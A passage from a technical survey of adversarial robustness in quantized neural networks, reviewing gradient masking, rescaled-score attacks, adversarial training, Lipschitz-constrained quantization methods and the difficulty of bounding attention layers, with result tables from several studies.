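The masking caused by large scores has a simple remedy. Gupta and Ajanthan (2022), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, multiply all scores by a positive number β before computing the loss. This leaves the predictions and the adversarial perturbations as they were and changes only the gradient. With respect to the input, the gradient is

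β · (p(β) − y) · J

where p(β) lists the class probabilities computed from the rescaled scores, and y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. J is the matrix of slopes of each score with respect to each pixel value. If β is large, the network is almost certain of the correct class and p(β) − y vanishes. If β is close to 0, the factor β itself makes the gradient vanish. The attack needs a value in between.

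Gupta and Ajanthan give two ways to choose β. One sets the average singular value of βJ to 1, so that the network neither enlarges nor shrinks the gradient on average, and lowers β further if the probability of the correct class would still exceed 99%. The other searches for the β that makes the gradient most sensitive to small changes in the input. The rest of the attack is ordinary PGD, run here with 20 steps and a budget of 8/255. The next table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy when β is chosen from the singular values.

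| Network | Binarized | PGD | PGD, 20 restarts | PGD, rescaled scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Nothing | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18 | Weights | 26.98% | 17.91% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18 | Weights and activations | 8.57% | 1.94% | 0.03% |
| VGG-16 | Nothing | 0.04% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| VGG-16 | Weights | 47.32% | 38.49% | 0.00% |
| VGG-16 | Weights and activations | 78.01% | 59.26% | 0.01% |

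The fully binarized VGG-16 appeared to keep 78% of its predictions correct under attack, and 59% with 20 random restarts. Rescaling the scores reduced this to almost zero with no extra attack steps. Two of the usual tests had indicated gradient masking, because more PGD steps did not strengthen the attack and perturbations from a full-precision network reduced accuracy more than white-box ones. The budget test did not reveal the masking, because accuracy fell normally as the perturbation budget grew.

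Standard strong attacks did not always match the rescaled attack. The fully binarized ResNet-18 kept 6.3% accuracy under Auto-PGD and 21.5% under the gradient-free Square attack, compared with 0.03% under the rescaled attack. The full AutoAttack set, which includes both Auto-PGD and Square, might have done better, but its results on networks with quantized activations evidently need checking with an attack designed for such networks.

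Bernhard and colleagues found no gradient masking in networks with binarized weights, but Gupta and Ajanthan found a great deal. A likely reason is the last layer, which Bernhard and colleagues left in full precision and Gupta and Ajanthan binarized. Weights of −1 and 1 in that layer can produce very large scores. Ordinary attacks completely defeated binarized ImageNet networks, which usually keep their first and last layers in full precision.

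A Lipschitz penalty probably makes this kind of masking rarer, since it discourages large weights and hence large scores. It does not remove the jumps in the activations, which can still mask the gradients of DQ networks.

Adversarially trained networks held up much better. With binarized weights, ResNet-18 kept 41.3% accuracy under ordinary PGD and 40.7% under the rescaled attack, while the full-precision network fell from 48.7% to 47.2%. The binarized network's robustness therefore seems genuine, but lower than the full-precision network's. A badly chosen β can make the rescaled attack weaker. With β fixed at 0.1, the binarized network kept 54.2% accuracy.

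### The stage at which adversarial training takes place

Masking does not explain all the contradictions. Li, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness*, traced the rest to whether a study used adversarial training and at which stage. Researchers can start with random, ordinarily trained or adversarially trained weights, then either round the network directly or continue with quantization-aware training on clean or attacked images.

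They tried these combinations with ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, using the same number of bits for weights and activations. Each cell contains clean accuracy followed by accuracy under PGD at 8/255.

| Quantization | Starting weights | 4 bits | 8 bits | Full precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training | Ordinary | 87.9% / 0.0% | 92.0% / 0.0% | 92.2% / 0.0% |
| After training | Adversarially trained | 76.2% / 47.8% | 77.0% / 46.6% | 77.1% / 46.4% |
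| During training on clean images | Random | 91.2% / 0.0% | 91.3% / 0.0% | 91.7% / 0.0% |
| During training on clean images | Adversarially trained | 89.0% / 0.1% | 90.5% / 0.0% | 90.9% / 0.0% |
| During adversarial training | Random | 72.2% / 45.8% | 74.4% / 46.8% | 76.3% / 46.8% |
| During adversarial training | Ordinary | 65.0% / 50.3% | 67.2% / 36.9% | 70.7% / 41.3% |
| During adversarial training | Adversarially trained | 76.2% / 48.5% | 77.4% / 47.4% | 77.5% / 46.3% |

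Adversarial training affects robustness far more than the number of bits does. Without it, PGD reduced accuracy to nearly zero at every precision. Rounding an adversarially trained network preserved its robustness, but further training on clean images erased it. The same happened to the full-precision version, so the clean training caused the loss, not the rounding. An engineer who fine-tunes a robust network on clean images for low-precision hardware could therefore lose all of its robustness while seeing clean accuracy rise.

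When Li and colleagues round an adversarially trained network, its robust accuracy rises slightly, from 46.4% in full precision to 47.8% at 4 bits, although they describe robustness as falling with fewer bits. A difference this small may be due to chance, since the results do not include repeated runs. The results are harder to interpret for networks that began adversarial training from ordinary weights. Their robust accuracy jumps from 36.9% at 8 bits to 50.3% at 4 bits while clean accuracy falls, which may reflect unstable training or masking. All of these robustness figures come from PGD attacks alone.

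The conclusion also depends on the perturbation budget. At 1/255, without adversarial training, reducing the activations to 2 bits raised accuracy under PGD by 33.5 points, while reducing the weights to 2 bits raised it by 7.3. Lin and colleagues had found that rounding removes small perturbations and enlarges larger ones, so part of this gain may be real. But activation quantization also makes some gradient-based attacks fail, so a single PGD result can't establish how much of it is real.

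An experiment with a budget of 1/255 can thus show that fewer bits help, while one with 8/255 shows no robustness at any precision. Ordinary networks lost accuracy under FGSM at 8/255 as the number of bits fell, which is the vulnerability that motivated DQ. Under PGD at the same budget, all of these networks keep so little accuracy that the number of bits hardly matters.

Adversarial training with seven PGD steps takes about seven times as long as ordinary training. Li and colleagues used a method that takes less computation, training a quantized network to imitate a robust one. With 6 bits, the quantized network reached 48.5% accuracy under PGD, and 47.9% when it used only 1% of the training data.

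### Recent tests at low and moderate precision

Some researchers still claim that quantizing a network to very few bits protects it. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique, 2025) tested ImageNet networks against attacks including FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack. The 2-bit and 4-bit networks kept more accuracy than the full-precision one at small perturbation budgets, but their accuracy fell more steeply as the budget grew. The paper's explanation is that low precision distorts the gradients, which would mean that quantization masks the gradients rather than making the network robust.

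A separate comparison supports this suspicion. Under 20-step PGD with a budget of 0.03, close to 8/255, an ordinary full-precision network kept 3.2% accuracy and one quantized after training kept 8.3%. A network given quantization-aware training without adversarial examples kept 52.6%, although Li and colleagues found 0% for such networks at about the same budget. The attack may also have been weak against all the networks. The adversarially trained full-precision network lost only 3.8 points, falling from 78.3% to 74.5%, whereas Li and colleagues tested one with similar clean accuracy that lost about 31 points.

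Guesmi and colleagues also tested adversarial patches, which visibly change a small area of the image instead of slightly changing every pixel. They computed 6 × 6 patches on full-precision CIFAR-10 networks and applied them to quantized ones. Against VGG-16, one kind of patch succeeded on 87% of images at full precision and 77% at 2 bits. Another still succeeded on 49% at 2 bits, down from 96% at full precision, although the paper claims that success rates stay above 70%.

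A Lipschitz bound offers little protection against adversarial patches. A 6 × 6 patch covers 108 colour values, and changing each by half the brightness range gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 5.2. That is three times the maximum length under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and changes this large easily cross several rounding thresholds.

Quantization to 8 bits has almost no effect on robustness in careful tests. *AERIAL* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026) studied networks that use electrical brain signals (EEG) to classify which of four movements a person is imagining. The tests used recordings from nine people, three training runs per person, and PGD with 20 steps and five restarts. Without an attack, the EEGNet classifier reached 57.4% accuracy in both full precision and 8-bit form. Under PGD, its accuracy was 22.8% in full precision, 22.6% when quantized after training, and 22.5% with quantization-aware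 training.

Perturbations transferred almost completely between the full-precision network and the network quantized after training. Those computed on the full-precision network did 99.4% as much damage to the quantized one as a direct attack did, and the figure was 99.7% in the other direction. The two networks' gradients were nearly parallel. In a pilot, accuracy was the same after 10, 20 and 50 PGD steps, which suggests that the attack had converged. These checks make severe gradient masking unlikely, although no gradient-free attack was tested.

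Rehman and Shafique also removed half of the weights from some networks. Direct attacks remained just as effective, but perturbations transferred less well, keeping 93% to 96% of the direct attack's effect on EEGNet. A defender who tested only transferred attacks would have mistaken this for a gain in robustness. They also ran the 8-bit networks on a small commercial computer. Its predictions matched those of the simulation in 95% to 98% of cases, with and without an attack, although it still performed some operations in full precision.

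Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues examined image classifiers for microcontrollers in *Breaking TinyML* (2026). They compared their results with those of Costa and Pinto (2024), who found 8-bit networks much more robust than full-precision ones. The figures are accuracies on CIFAR-10, where all the networks classified 84% to 89% of clean images correctly.

| Attack | 8-bit network | Full-precision network |
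|---|---|---|
| ZOO (Costa and Pinto) | 87.5% | 24.7% |
| Square, ℓ∞ (Costa and Pinto) | 82.3% | 6.1% |
| Boundary (Costa and Pinto) | 6.5% | 7.7% |
| Transferred PGD, 8/255 | 38.0% | 40.2% |

The ZOO and Square attacks measure small changes in the network's confidence, which rounding can hide. The Boundary attack uses only the predicted class and succeeded against both networks, although its perturbations were larger for the 8-bit one (0.08 in the ℓ∞ norm, compared with 0.01). Huckelberry and colleagues avoided the quantizer by computing their perturbations on a full-precision substitute. Their attack lowered accuracy by 47.3 points on the 8-bit network and 44.6 on the full-precision one, so the weakness is almost entirely common to both, although they describe the attack as exploiting weaknesses specific to quantized hardware. On a person-detection task, the full-precision network lost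 slightly more accuracy.

### What a convincing test requires

A test of a Lipschitz-bounded quantized network should start with four versions of the same network: one with neither the Lipschitz constraint nor activation quantizers, one with each alone, and one with both. All four should get the same adversarial training, and several training runs of each would show how much of any difference is due to chance. The layers' Lipschitz constants, including those of the convolutions and batch normalization, should be measured after training, because a penalty doesn't guarantee that they stay within the bound.

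The white-box attack has to suit the quantizer. It should use several smooth approximations of the quantizer's step function as well as the straight-through estimator, rescale the output scores, and run for hundreds of steps from many starting points until accuracy stops falling. AutoAttack is a useful common standard, but it was not designed for activation quantizers, so gradient-free attacks and transferred perturbations should supplement it. The unquantized version of the same network is probably a better source of transferred perturbations than an unrelated model. An image should count as robust only if every attack fails on it.

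Researchers should also report accuracy over a range of perturbation budgets, from 1/255, where rounding may remove the perturbations, up to budgets so large that accuracy must reach zero. If the network is meant for a particular device, a final run on that device can confirm that the simulated rounding matches the device's.

The main studies each cover part of this.

| Study | Lipschitz constraint | Quantized activations | Strongest attacks |
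|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Yes | Yes | PGD with up to 20 steps, transferred PGD |
| Tao and Wong | Yes, for DQ | Yes | 20-step PGD, transferred PGD |
| Chiron and colleagues | Yes | No | AutoAttack |
| Gupta and Ajanthan | No | Yes | PGD with rescaled scores, Auto-PGD, Square |
| Li and colleagues | No | Yes | 20-step PGD, AutoAttack |

None of these studies applies AutoAttack or an attack designed for the quantizer to a network with both a Lipschitz constraint and quantized activations. The best DQ result, 50% accuracy under PGD after adversarial training, is therefore provisional. Most of that accuracy may well hold up under a stronger attack, since the rescaled attack lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained network with binarized weights by less than a percentage point. But DQ added only six or seven points, and it used 1-bit activations, which are especially prone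 to masking. A stronger attack could remove DQ's gain even if the network stayed fairly robust.

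## How else have Lipschitz constants guided quantization?

Defensive Quantization (DQ) limits the network's Lipschitz constant during training. Lipschitz constants can also be used to measure the effect of rounding, because the spectral norm of a layer's rounding error bounds how far rounding can move the layer's output. Most researchers who use them this way quantize weights but keep activations in full precision, so their networks cannot remove a perturbation by rounding. Some aim to preserve a network's existing robustness, while others are concerned only with rounding errors.

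### Choosing a quantizer for each layer

Song, Fallon and Li (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Weight-quantized Neural Networks*, compare a layer's output for a clean input x with the quantized layer's output for an attacked input x + Δx. The difference is

(W + ΔW)(x + Δx) − Wx = WΔx + ΔWx + ΔWΔx

where ΔW is the rounding error in the weights. WΔx is the perturbation after the original weights have acted on it, and ΔWx is the effect of rounding on the clean input. They neglect ΔWΔx because both of its factors are small.

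The length of ΔWx is at most ‖ΔW‖ · ‖x‖, and x is usually much longer than the perturbation, so even a small rounding error matters. A CIFAR-10 image whose pixel values have a root mean square of 0.5 has length 27.7. If ‖ΔW‖ is 0.1, rounding can move the output by up to 2.8, whereas an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 can move the output of a non-expansive layer by at most 1.74.

Song and colleagues rounded the weights of trained networks to 3 bits. They compared ordinary training, PGD adversarial training and feedback learning, which retrains a network on generated examples to move its decision boundaries away from the data. The table gives results for a wide 32-layer residual network on CIFAR-10.

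| Training | Clean, full precision | Clean, 3-bit weights | PGD, full precision | PGD, 3-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 47.9% | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 19.8% | 66.8% | 17.9% |
| Feedback learning | 93.8% | 90.1% | 4.0% | 5.9% |

Rounding damaged the adversarially trained network most. The difference was larger on MNIST, where its clean accuracy fell from 98.4% to 42.7% while the ordinary network lost 0.2 points. Li and colleagues later rounded an adversarially trained ResNet-20 to 4 bits without losing robustness, so such damage is not inevitable. But they used a different network and rounding method, and 4 bits allow twice as many levels as 3.

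To explain the damage, Song and colleagues measured the size of the rounding error, ‖ΔW‖, in the last five layers of the CIFAR-10 networks. In the final layer, it was largest for the adversarially trained network, at more than 2. They concluded that the last layers matter most. The evidence for this is thin, because the feedback-learning network had the largest rounding errors in the other four layers, yet quantization damaged it least. They also did not measure the earlier layers.

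Their remedy combines feedback learning with a formula that changes the weights w of the last few layers after training:

F(w) = sgn(w) · ln(1 + 255|w|) / ln 256

The formula turns a weight of 0.01 into 0.23 and one of 0.1 into 0.59. The paper describes this step as gradient masking, and the results support that description. With 3-bit weights, the network kept 86.9% accuracy under PGD but only 23.1% under Carlini and Wagner's attack. An ordinary full-precision network with the formula applied had 95.3% accuracy under BIM, above its clean accuracy of 94.1%, but 5.3% under Carlini and Wagner's attack. Larger weights probably produce larger scores, which can make gradients vanish in the way Gupta and Ajanthan described.

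They also implemented DQ. Their results were worse than those Lin and colleagues had reported, and the penalty took too much computation in deep and wide networks, so they left DQ out of their comparison and published no figures for it.

A year later, Song, Ranjan and Li (2021), in *Layer-wise Adversarial-aware Quantization Optimization for Improving Robustness*, turned the measurement into a procedure for choosing each layer's quantizer. It starts with 1 bit and adds bits until the rounded matrix meets two conditions:

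- Its spectral norm is at most 110% of the original matrix's.
- The spectral norm of ΔW is at most 0.3, or at most 1.5 if the original matrix has a norm of 3 or more.

The procedure does this once with evenly spaced levels and once with logarithmic levels, which lie closer together near zero, as 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛ do. It keeps the version with the smaller ‖ΔW‖. The researchers set the thresholds by trial and do not prove that they are right. The 110% rule is also loose for a deep network, because the product bound would grow by a factor of 21 if all 32 layers used the full allowance.

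They applied the procedure to an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. In the last column, the attacker knew the network's architecture but not its weights, and had a larger perturbation budget.

| Weights | Clean | PGD | Carlini and Wagner | PGD, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 87.3% | 46.8% | 54.2% | 80.6% |
| 3 bits, even levels | 19.8% | 17.7% | 19.3% | 16.5% |
| 3 bits, logarithmic levels | 33.9% | 28.5% | 31.6% | 27.1% |
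| Chosen for each layer | 81.8% | 48.6% | 60.1% | 75.7% |

The procedure recovered the full-precision network's accuracy under white-box PGD and most of its clean accuracy, using an average of 2.8 bits per layer, fewer than the uniform 3-bit network. It selected logarithmic levels for every layer, with 4 bits for layers 1, 2 and 32, 2 bits for nine layers in the middle, and 3 bits for the rest. Removing bits from the middle layers is unlikely to have helped, so almost all of the improvement over the uniform logarithmic network must come from the extra bit in layers 1, 2 and 32.

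The spectral norms fit this reading. Among the layers whose settings changed, ‖ΔW‖ kept a mean of 0.26 while its standard deviation fell from 0.39 to 0.13, so the procedure mainly lowered the norm in the few worst layers. But engineers often give the first and last layers extra bits without computing any norms. Song and colleagues did not compare their procedure with that rule, so it is unclear how much the Lipschitz constant contributed.

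On MNIST, the logarithmic quantization levels raised accuracy under white-box PGD from 40.2% to 81.6%, and choosing the quantizer for each layer added only 0.8 points. The full-precision network had 94.4% accuracy under the same attack, so the claim that the method restores full-precision robustness holds only for CIFAR-10.

### Keeping the full-precision network's constant

In a binary network, every weight and activation is −1 or 1. Such weights can't meet DQ's target of a spectral norm of 1 unless a separate scale factor shrinks them. For example, a 64 × 64 matrix of −1s and 1s has a spectral norm of at least 8, because the squares of its 64 singular values add up to 4,096 and the largest square can't be below their average of 64.

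Shang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Lipschitz Continuity Retained Binary Neural Network*, aim for a different target. During training, a binary network keeps a full-precision copy of its weights, which the optimizer updates and the network then binarizes. Their penalty keeps each binary layer's Lipschitz constant close to that of its full-precision counterpart, whatever that constant is. For layer k of L it adds

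((B_k / F_k − 1) · β^(k−L))²

to the loss, where B_k and F_k are estimates for the binary and the full-precision layer. The constant β is greater than 1, so later layers count more. If the two estimates agree, the penalty is zero. Spectral normalization, in contrast, sets every layer's norm to 1.

The method estimates the spectral norm of a layer's weight matrix W from activations instead of weights. Let A be a matrix whose columns are the activations entering the layer for a batch of images, so that WA contains the activations leaving it. The method forms the matrix G = AᵀWA, which contains the inner product of every input with every output, and uses power iteration to find the largest eigenvalue of GᵀG. If the columns of A are perpendicular, have length 1 and span the whole space, this eigenvalue is exactly the square of W's spectral norm.

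In practice, the columns cannot span the whole space, because a batch of 128 images covers at most 128 directions, while a feature map with 16 channels of 32 × 32 values has 16,384. If the columns are perpendicular and have length 1, the estimate can then be too low but never too high. For example, if W rotates the plane by 90° and the batch contains only the input (1, 0), the output is (0, 1). The inner product of the input and output is 0, so the estimated norm is 0 although the true norm is 1.

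Shang and colleagues' reason for avoiding the weights is also unconvincing. They say the usual calculation fails because binarization makes the weight matrix extremely sparse, but a matrix of −1s and 1s contains no zeros, and power iteration works on it as on any other matrix. Their theory also assigns a finite Lipschitz constant to the sign function that binarizes the activations, by replacing it with the clipped straight line used to compute gradients. The deployed network still uses the sign function, which jumps at zero, so the network has no finite Lipschitz constant.

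The penalty nevertheless raised the ImageNet accuracy of a binary ResNet-18 from 58.1% to 59.6%, compared with 69.6% for the full-precision network. It also lengthened training by about 20%. The robustness experiments used ImageNet-C, which applies 19 common corruptions such as noise, blur and fog to the ImageNet validation images. At the highest severity, the penalty reduced the mean corruption error from 89.2% to 84.9% for one binary network and from 87.5% to 84.8% for another.

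These tests use common corruptions, not adversarial attacks. There is little reason to expect the penalty to help against an attacker. An ordinary full-precision network loses almost all its accuracy under PGD, and a binary network that matches its Lipschitz constants would probably have the same weakness.

### Letting perturbations through

In *In-Distribution Consistency Regularization Improves the Generalization of Quantization-Aware Training*, Pang, Cai and colleagues (2024) leave the layers unconstrained, unlike in DQ, so that perturbations can reach all of them. Their method creates two altered versions of each training image, for example by shifting it and changing its colours. The quantized network classifies one version, and a second network, whose weights are a running average of the quantized network's weights over training, classifies the other. Training penalises any difference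 between the two predictions, in addition to the usual loss.

Pang and colleagues start from the fact that changing a layer's input can have the same effect as changing its weights. If a weight of 0.5 multiplies an input of 2, raising either by 10% gives 1.1. A network that learns to give the same answer for altered images should therefore also tolerate small changes in its weights, such as rounding. However, an altered image can train a layer to do this only if the alteration reaches that layer. In a network with 50 layers and a Lipschitz constant of 0.9 per layer, at most about 0.5% of the alteration would be left at the end. Pang and colleagues therefore want the product of the layers' constants to stay well away from zero. They expect most layers to have constants above 1 anyway, so they neither check nor control them.

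This conflicts less with DQ than it seems to. DQ's penalty pushes every singular value towards 1, and an orthogonal layer neither shrinks nor amplifies a perturbation. The argument counts only against layers that shrink their inputs. It also relies on the Lipschitz constant measuring how much of a perturbation gets through, but the constant is only an upper limit. A layer with a constant of 10 may still be insensitive to the direction in which a particular image has changed.

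The table compares the method with LSQ, a standard form of quantization-aware training that learns the step size. Weights and activations have 4 bits.

| Network and dataset | Full precision | LSQ | With consistency penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 88.72% | 86.69% | 90.48% |
| MobileNetV1, CIFAR-10 | 85.52% | 82.39% | 86.23% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 71.00% | 71.10% | 70.85% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 77.00% | 76.70% | 76.93% |

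The 3.8-point gain for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 may be overstated, because LSQ reached 88.36% on the same network with only 2-bit weights. The penalty made almost no difference on ImageNet.

On CIFAR-100, the two MobileNets did worse with the penalty than with a competing method. Pang and colleagues attribute this to smaller Lipschitz constants on that dataset, but the constants they estimated were larger there than on CIFAR-10. The first layer of MobileNetV1 had an estimated constant of 25.5 on CIFAR-100 and 6.0 on CIFAR-10.

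Their robustness test added Gaussian noise to images and measured how much the outputs varied. LSQ increased this variation compared with the full-precision network, and the consistency penalty reduced it. The noise was random, so the test doesn't show whether the network would withstand an attack.

### Rounding errors without an attacker

Rounding errors in the weights of early layers pass through all the later layers, much as an adversarial perturbation does. Two preprints from October 2026 use this similarity to quantize networks more accurately, but neither tests adversarial robustness.

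Scholten, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Denoising*, work on language models and round only the weights, after training. The fastest methods round all layers in parallel, but each layer is then prepared for clean inputs and receives inputs that already contain the errors of earlier layers. Rounding the layers one after another lets each compensate for those errors, but takes much longer. Their method stays parallel and prepares every layer for random noise instead. For a layer with weights W, input x and noise η, it looks for rounded weights Ŵ that minimize the average of

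‖Ŵ(x + λη) − W(x + ρη)‖² + α‖Ŵ − W‖²

The number λ sets how much noise the rounded layer receives, and ρ sets how much of that noise remains in the desired output. With ρ smaller than λ, the layer has to remove some of the noise. The constant α keeps the new weights close to the old ones.

The part of the noise added directly at a layer's input acts as a penalty that pulls the weights for each input channel towards a smaller version of themselves. The scale factor is

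s = (α + ρλσ²) / (α + λ²σ²)

where σ² is the variance of that noise in the channel. With α = 1, λ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, a channel with σ² = 0.1 has a target of 95% of its original weights, and one with σ² = 4 has a target of 60%. The method adds more noise to channels with large activations, so it shrinks their weights most.

This loosely connects the method to the Lipschitz constant. In Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, the preprocessing lowered the Frobenius norm of all 112 weight matrices. The Frobenius norm is an upper bound on the spectral norm, but it can fall while the spectral norm stays the same if only the smaller singular values shrink.

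Scholten and colleagues measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is lower for better language models. Llama-3.2-1B had a perplexity of 11.33 in 16-bit precision. With 3-bit weights, its perplexity was 17.07 after parallel rounding, 16.51 with the new method and 15.29 with the best sequential method. The new method closed 31% of the gap between parallel and sequential rounding. For three larger models, it closed between 18% and 30%.

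They also found that errors in early layers matter most. Using sequential rounding for only the first quarter of the blocks closed 40–60% of the gap. They suggest that this is because early errors pass through more layers, but also that the later layers of language models may contribute less to the output. They describe the robustness they seek as average-case and leave adversarial perturbations to future work.

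Houache, Traonmilin and Aujol (2026), in *Layerwise Error Attribution for Fast and Robust Mixed-Precision Post-Training Quantization*, decide how many bits each part of a network should get. They split the error eₖ after layer k into two parts:

eₖ = Wₖeₖ₋₁ + ΔWₖĥₖ₋₁

Wₖeₖ₋₁ is the error carried over from earlier layers, and ΔWₖĥₖ₋₁ is the new error from rounding layer k, whose input in the quantized network is ĥₖ₋₁. Spectral norms bound both parts, but a large ‖ΔWₖ‖ does no harm if the activations never point in the direction that ΔWₖ stretches. Houache and colleagues therefore measure the new error on sample images, using activations from the full-precision network. Their score for a block of layers is the mean of this error plus about 4.5 standard deviations. The algorithm starts with 8 bits everywhere and repeatedly removes bits from the block whose score rises least for the memory saved.

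They tested it on DRUNet, a network that removes noise from photographs, with an average of 4 bits per weight. Image quality, measured as the ratio of signal to error, was 34.66 dB in full precision, 28.98 dB with 4 bits in every layer and 34.40 dB with the new method. CLADO, an existing method that also models interactions between layers, reached 34.41 dB but took 2,570 times as long to choose the bits when both methods had the same options.

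The method's robustness is to non-adversarial corruption of the sample images used to choose the bits. When the researchers blacked out about half the pixels in those images, quality on intact test images stayed at 34.43 dB with their method and fell to 27.82 dB with CLADO. The Lipschitz constant helped to derive the method, but the algorithm doesn't use it to choose the bits. The final score ignores Wₖeₖ₋₁, so the algorithm doesn't account for how much later layers amplify an error.

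### Why attention blocks a direct transfer

Bounding the weight matrices, as DQ does, is not enough to control a transformer's Lipschitz constant. Its attention layers replace each token, a vector that represents a piece of the input, with a weighted average of all the tokens. The weights of this average also depend on the tokens.

Attention has no global Lipschitz constant, even when every weight matrix is the number 1. Suppose there are three tokens, each a single number: 0, 10 and −10. To update the first token x₁, attention averages all three tokens, giving each token xⱼ a weight proportional to exp(x₁xⱼ). Since x₁ is 0, the weights are equal and the average is 0. If an attacker changes x₁ to 0.01, the weights shift towards 10 and the average becomes 0.67, which is 67 times the change. If the other tokens are 100 and −100, the same change raises the average to 57.5, about 5,750 times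 the change. With t and −t as the other tokens, the slope at x₁ = 0 is (1 + 2t²)/3, which grows without limit as t increases.

The product bound for a network with such a layer is infinite, and no penalty on the weight matrices can make it finite. Rounding does not solve the problem either. An activation quantizer with a step size of 0.4, placed before the attention layer, would usually remove a change of 0.01 in x₁, but it can enlarge that change to 0.4 if x₁ lies close to a rounding threshold. When the other tokens are 10 and −10 and x₁ rises from 0 to 0.4, the average rises from 0 to about 9.8.

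Attention has a finite Lipschitz constant if the token vectors can't exceed a fixed length. Transformers usually apply layer normalization, which limits their length by rescaling each one to a standard size. But it divides by the spread of the token's entries, so it can amplify a perturbation, as batch normalization does during training. For example, it turns (0.01, −0.01) into about (1, −1) and (−0.01, 0.01) into about (−1, 1), enlarging the difference roughly a hundredfold. Newhouse and colleagues avoided both problems by changing the attention and removing the normalization, but their bound on the Lipschitz constant of an accurate language model was still far too large to serve as a guarantee.

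The perturbation budget is a further difficulty for language models. An attacker who edits text replaces whole tokens, and the vectors for the old and new tokens may be far apart, so the perturbation can already be large at the first layer. Vision transformers take images as input, so the usual budgets still apply, but their attention layers have the same unbounded slope.
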